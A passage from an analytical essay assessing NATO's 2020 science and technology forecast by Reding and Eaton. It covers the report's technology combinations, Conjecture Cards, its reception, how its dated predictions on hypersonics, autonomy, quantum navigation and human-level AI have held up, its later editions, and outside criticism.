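- Space, hypersonics and materials: cheap, strong, heat-resistant materials and 3D-printed engine parts make spacecraft and hypersonic vehicles more affordable and reliable.

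Data appears in four of the combinations and AI in three, always alongside data. Quantum, space and materials appear twice each, and the other three areas once each. Data and AI are general-purpose tools, so one would expect them to recur, but the repetition makes the list less varied than it looks. The entries for biotechnology and materials contain nearly the same claim, that AI can search large bodies of data for useful designs, and share some wording.

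The combination of space, hypersonics and materials is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Reding and Eaton call new heat-resistant materials "essential" for practical and affordable systems, yet they expected hypersonic platforms to mature by 2025 and novel materials only by 2040. Perhaps they thought the first weapons would be expensive ones made from existing materials and cheaper ones would follow, but they do not say so. The data and quantum entry also has a timing problem, because it includes scientific discoveries whose disruptive effects they expected only after 2040, when the forecast ends.

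None of the six combinations has a rating for impact, readiness or horizon, and Reding and Eaton do not explain how they chose them. The missing ratings are a significant gap because, if disruption comes mainly from combinations, planners need to know when each one will be usable, and the 27 separate ratings don't show this. A planner could take the latest date among the parts as a rough guide. That would put satellites with quantum sensors at 2040, which agrees with the 20 years Reding and Eaton give in the text. But this assumes that somebody will combine the parts as soon as they are ready.

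### Conjecture Cards

The appendices include "Conjecture Cards" to make the technologies easier to picture. Each card describes an imagined future use in a sentence or so. The organisers had tried earlier versions in the workshops. The Conjecture Cards are quite different from the experts' Technology Watch Cards.

The AI appendix has nine of these. One, "Virtual Command Advisor", describes a hypothetical system that advises commanders in real time, using "human-like reasoning" and lessons from previous operations. Others cover routing vehicles efficiently, producing or detecting fake media, and using people's social media and surveillance records to predict how they will behave.

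These ideas vary greatly in difficulty, and the cards give no dates or probabilities. Routing vehicles is a familiar problem in commercial logistics. Human-like advice on a whole military operation is far more ambitious, and Reding and Eaton thought human-level general AI unlikely within 20 years. A narrower adviser might not need general AI, but the card does not specify how much reasoning the adviser would do.

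The cards are useful for starting a discussion, especially among officers who know more about operations than about algorithms. They can also influence the discussion, since someone who has just read about a virtual adviser is more likely to suggest something similar. Reding and Eaton warn readers not to treat the cards as a sign of what NATO is researching or plans to research. The warning is sensible because some cards describe deceiving an enemy with faked communications or choosing targets automatically.

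### Publication and launch

The title page lists D.F. Reding and J. Eaton as the authors. Eaton had also written the STO's summary of the 2018 workshops. Air Chief Marshal Sir Stuart Peach, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, and Bryan Wells, the Chief Scientist, each wrote a foreword. Peach discussed the need to keep adapting to new threats, and Wells described the evidence and thanked the organisations that had helped.

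The STO cleared the report for unlimited public release and distributed it free of charge, with printed copies on request. It barred anyone from selling the report or reproducing it commercially, but teachers and others could use extracts if they credited the STO. These terms suited the aim of an open discussion because people outside NATO could obtain the same text as NATO officials.

The report carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy, so it could include speculation, and 30 governments did not have to agree on every date. NATO's leaders nevertheless took the report seriously. Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană launched it and said that it "will guide research at NATO and our Allies". The launch took place between March 2020 and that summer, when *Technology disruption*, a magazine article, reported his remarks.

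In its announcement, NATO stressed collective security and the need to stay at the forefront of technology. It linked the forecast to the technologies that heads of state and government had endorsed in London in December 2019, and named big data, AI, robotics, space, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons as examples. It did not mention quantum technology, materials, I2D2 or the disclaimer.

The announcement also said that the work drew on the insights of some 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts, which is the size of the STO's whole network. The identifiable expert contributions, such as the Technology Watch Cards and the two workshops, involved far fewer people. The 6,000 may have contributed indirectly through their research, but the figure does not mean that they all voted on the dates.

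George Allison, editor of the *UK Defence Journal*, reproduced the announcement almost word for word. Army Technology, a trade news site, had clearly used the report itself, as it listed the eight areas, six combinations and four characteristics and noted the legal and policy obstacles. It also reported Reding and Eaton's warning that adversaries may use the same technologies differently from NATO, and set their remarks on China's AI plans beside analysts' fears that China could overtake the United States in military technology. The French diplomat Benoit d'Aboville, in *NATO: political choices for disruptive technologies*, called the report "a good starting point" for a complicated debate.

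Army Technology repeatedly wrote that "NATO thinks" or "NATO believes" something, which the disclaimer was meant to prevent. It gave none of the ratings for the 27 focus areas. For timing, both it and *Technology disruption* quoted the broad division between disruptive and emergent technologies, the part of the forecast that agrees least well with the detailed ratings.

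## How the forecasts have held up

Reding and Eaton cite a single paper to support their statement that earlier studies have anticipated technology successfully over broad time horizons. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so their own laboratory had reason to use the kind of forecast they were assessing.

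### Predictions for 2020

The predictions came from a news magazine, a think-tank report, an Army study project, a novel, and a book by O'Hanlon, whose impact scale NATO later adapted. Kott and Perconti turned them into 81 short statements, one of which was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of the statements, more than any other source.

Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the statements in the fields they knew, making 637 assessments in all. A statement counted as entirely true if some technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests (TRL 8), was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The experts could also give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

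The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65. Sensing did best, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets did worst, at 0.50. Some failures in that last group were unavoidable because the list includes both a forecast that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and a forecast that no aircraft or ground vehicle would. Still, an older study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct in computers and communications and less than 50% in other fields.

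A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found much lower accuracy. Only 14% of forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead succeeded, against 38–39% of shorter ones. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would have had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti were less strict about timing and accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived.

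The choice of test makes a big difference. If NATO's 27 focus areas did as well as Kott and Perconti's statements, 20 or 21 would mature by the stated year. At the success rates Fye and colleagues found, only about nine would mature close to that year. These comparisons are rough because the technologies and definitions differ. But Reding and Eaton give a specific year for every focus area, so it seems fair to judge each forecast by how close it comes.

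Kott and Perconti's study has other limits, which do not all push the score in the same direction:

- They published in 2018, so a technology that arrived in 2019 would have counted as a failure. This probably made the forecasters look slightly worse than they were.
- They left out statements that were too vague to assess, which probably made the forecasters look better.
- They turned conditional forecasts into flat ones. "Possible by 2020 if the research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". The study therefore can't show whether the forecasters knew how uncertain they were.
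- They did not count the technologies that forecasters had failed to predict. A forecaster could get a perfect score and still overlook the most important invention of the period.

Kott and Perconti write that failing to foresee a technology is as serious a problem as predicting one that never comes.

The study is best read as support for using the NATO report's forecasts to choose research directions. By the study's most generous measure, 72 of the 81 statements it examined (89%) pointed to research that was still active and promising. It gives some reason to trust the NATO report's forecasts about data and AI more than those about hypersonics and materials. It provides no support for the report's impact ratings, because it did not test such ratings. It provides little support for dates only five years away, because the forecasts it examined looked about 20 years ahead or more.

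### The focus areas due by 2025

Ten focus areas had a horizon of 2025. Reding and Eaton never define "fully mature", so anyone checking those dates has to choose a standard, and the result can depend on that choice.

The forecast on hypersonic weapons was true before it appeared, if one country's operational weapons are enough. Reding and Eaton report that Russia announced its Avangard glide vehicle had entered service at the end of 2019, and that China had deployed the DF-17 the same year, so they deserve no credit for predicting that. Their real forecast was that the United States would field hypersonic weapons by 2025, a date for which they cite Air Force material from 2016. To meet it, an American unit would have needed missiles it could fire in combat by the end of 2025, not just a successful test flight. That forecast still needs checking against American fielding records.

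**Autonomous systems.** A reasonable standard for this forecast is regular military use of uncrewed vehicles and software agents that do part of their work without an operator. Full autonomy would be too strict, because Reding and Eaton expected it in the near term only for simple tasks, such as part of a supply flight. The forecast looks right by the lower standard. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* (2025) described AI, robotics and autonomous systems as already giving armed forces a wider choice of operations. DefenseScoop (December 2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon was creating a command to unite its drone efforts, which suggests that the technology has moved beyond the laboratory. However, this evidence does not support Reding and Eaton's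 much stronger claim that autonomous systems would be "omnipresent in Alliance operations" by 2025 and beyond.

Reding and Eaton expected the first quantum navigation units to be about the size of a desktop computer and to go on ships and other large platforms, where they would track position without GPS. A mature system would be one that a navy relies on in ordinary service, not one on a sea trial. The summary table gives 2025 for precision navigation as a whole. That date was optimistic even by the report's own evidence, since the appendix on space says that quantum navigation systems for satellites could reach TRL 9 in 5 to 15 years, or between 2025 and 2035. Satellites are harder than ships, which may explain some of the difference. Whether any navy relied on such a system by the end of 2025 remains to be checked.

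Synthetic biology looks like the clearest miss of the four. In 2020 the NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) expected the field to be fully mature by 2025, though the 2020 appendix called its contributions speculative. In 2025 the STO wrote that synthetic biology would drive the "next revolutionary technology cycle" and have a revolutionary impact within 20 years. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a technology can mature before its effects arrive, but it would be odd to describe a fully mature field as the start of the next cycle.

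### Human-level AI and the supposed plateau

Reding and Eaton considered it unlikely that AI would match general human intelligence within 20 years, and thought the goal might be impossible. Their source for the timing was a 2018 article in The Verge about an informal survey by the writer Martin Ford. For his book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI to name a year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen of them answered, and their years ranged from 2029 (the futurist Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (the roboticist Rodney Brooks), with an average of 2099.

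The survey was weak support for a planning assumption. Its participants' answers spanned 171 years, and at least three of them chose a year before 2040, according to the list on the website of Packt, Ford's publisher. Reding and Eaton also left out Ford's caveat, reported in The Verge, that his group was more cautious than those in earlier surveys, which had tended towards estimates of about 30 years. Those earlier estimates would put even odds of human-level AI in the late 2040s, with a fair chance of it before 2040.

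Later surveys moved in that direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, answers to the same question had put the date at 2060. An estimate that moves 13 years between two surveys so close together is probably a poor basis for any firm date, early or late. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of respondents thought it likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that human-level AI existed, and 49% thought it unlikely.

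The 20-year forecast runs until 2040, so it has not failed. But AI in late 2026 is far more capable than a reader of the appendix would expect. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), every model they tried scored below 10%. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, all from one unreleased model.

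In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that two strong models still could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Human-level AI by 2040 therefore remains uncertain, but calling it "unlikely" now requires much stronger evidence than 18 guesses from 2018.

The warning about a plateau has held up less well, because AI progress did not level off. Reding and Eaton cite only two press articles, from 2017 and 2019, for the fears of another AI winter. They were right to report the worry, and they did not predict that a winter would come, but a planner who delayed investment because of the warning would have made a serious mistake.

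### What the forecast missed

The AI appendix does not mention large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that run today's chatbots and many AI agents. OpenAI had released an early one, GPT-2, in 2019, so the report's publication date doesn't fully explain the omission. The appendix does list "chat-bot" as a keyword and compares future military assistants to Siri and Alexa. Reding and Eaton looked to brain-inspired chips, probabilistic computing and learning from smaller sets of training data for new methods, while large language models advanced largely through training on much more data.

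Reding and Eaton predicted the uses of AI better than the technology itself, although O'Hanlon had found the uses of technology harder to predict. They expected AI to speed up science, which they called an area of "fundamental AI disruption", and the mathematics results of 2026 fit this forecast well. They also expected convincing fakes and automated accounts to make influence campaigns larger and more effective.

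The 2020 report warns in its chapter and appendix on quantum technology that quantum computers could break current encryption, and its summary table dates quantum information science to 2035. The AI appendix discusses software agents that look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, but it does not suggest that AI might find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The 2035 date concerned a different technology, so it would have been a poor guide to when to replace old encryption.

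The practical advice has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Reding and Eaton listed post-quantum encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers, as a subject for research. According to the two companies, the new weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. An ally that had switched early because of quantum computers would therefore also have protected itself against these weaknesses.

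Kott and Perconti's scoring would not have penalised the omission of large language models or AI codebreaking, because it covers only predictions that forecasters wrote down.

### The 2023 and 2025 editions

The STO published its next edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023–2043*, in March 2023 and expanded the technology areas from eight to ten. Energy and propulsion became a separate area, as did electronics and electromagnetics, which partly reversed the earlier merging.

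The 2025 edition made a bigger change. The NATO Science & Technology Organization organised it around six "macro trends" that combine technology with politics, economics and society:

- evolving competition areas, including space, cyberspace and the Arctic
- a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology
- a revolution in biotechnology
- a growing divide in access to resources
- fragmenting public trust
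- technology integration and dependencies, including reliance on private companies.

NATO's emphasis has shifted since 2020, as its treatment of AI-generated disinformation shows. The 2020 report had only a few lines on it, in the AI appendix, about what adversaries might do. By 2025 it was central to one of the six trends, and the NATO Science & Technology Organization described AI as already in use to reduce trust in governments, institutions and science.

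The method changed too. Respondents rated each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimated when it would reach full maturity, between 2025 and 2045. A chart shows how often they gave different answers, which improves on the 2020 tables by revealing some of the disagreement that a single year would hide.

The new forecasts, however, are harder to check. An observer can find out whether a navy uses quantum navigation, but it is unclear what it would mean for fragmenting public trust to reach "full maturity". Likewise, the judgement that interoperability (the ability of allied forces to work together) will become "more critical than ever" is sensible, but hardly anything that happens by 2045 could prove it wrong. Broad trends may be more useful to the senior leaders for whom the STO wrote the edition, but they are less useful to someone who wants to learn from the STO's mistakes.

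### Criticism from outside NATO

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, objects to the method and outlook of the 2025 edition. Its main objection to the method is that the STO mentions expert surveys and open-source analysis without saying how many experts took part, how it chose them or what role AI played in sorting the material. The article recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It also recommends checking how each trend would affect the others.

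The article's complaint about disclosure is plausible, although the article is not careful throughout and its notes date the 2025 edition to 2023. The first volume of the 2025 edition puts its methodology and list of contributors on one page, whereas the 2020 report has a ten-page appendix on method. Reding and Eaton were therefore more open about their sources, but the criticism still applies to their dates, which they do not explain, and they do not describe any Delphi rounds.

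*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* also argues that the STO extends existing trends and neglects sudden breaks, such as the arrival of artificial superintelligence. This criticism applies at least as well to the 2020 report. Reding and Eaton judged human-level AI unlikely and didn't explain what NATO should do if it came early. A short scenario would have taken little work and been useful even if they were right that it was unlikely.

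Another objection, only partly fair, is that the STO treats technology as an outside force that shapes politics, when politics and culture also shape technology. The 2020 report does approvingly quote a passage that compares technology to a stream nobody can dam. But Reding and Eaton also quote the historian Williamson Murray, who argued that ideas about how to fight matter more than technical sophistication, and they name culture, law, ethics and tolerance of risk as limits on what armed forces adopt.

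A fairer criticism in the article is that the STO acknowledges harmful uses without examining them in depth. The 2020 report contains repeated warnings that legal and ethical questions will be serious. It rates impact, maturity and timing, but has no comparable assessment of harm.

Reding and Eaton anticipated some of this. They called prediction difficult and their eight areas a simplification, and they warned that technologies rarely develop in a straight line and that parts of an area may develop very differently from the whole. These caveats show that Reding and Eaton did not claim certainty, but they are less useful to a planner, who would need to know which of the 27 dates were most likely to be wrong, and by how much.
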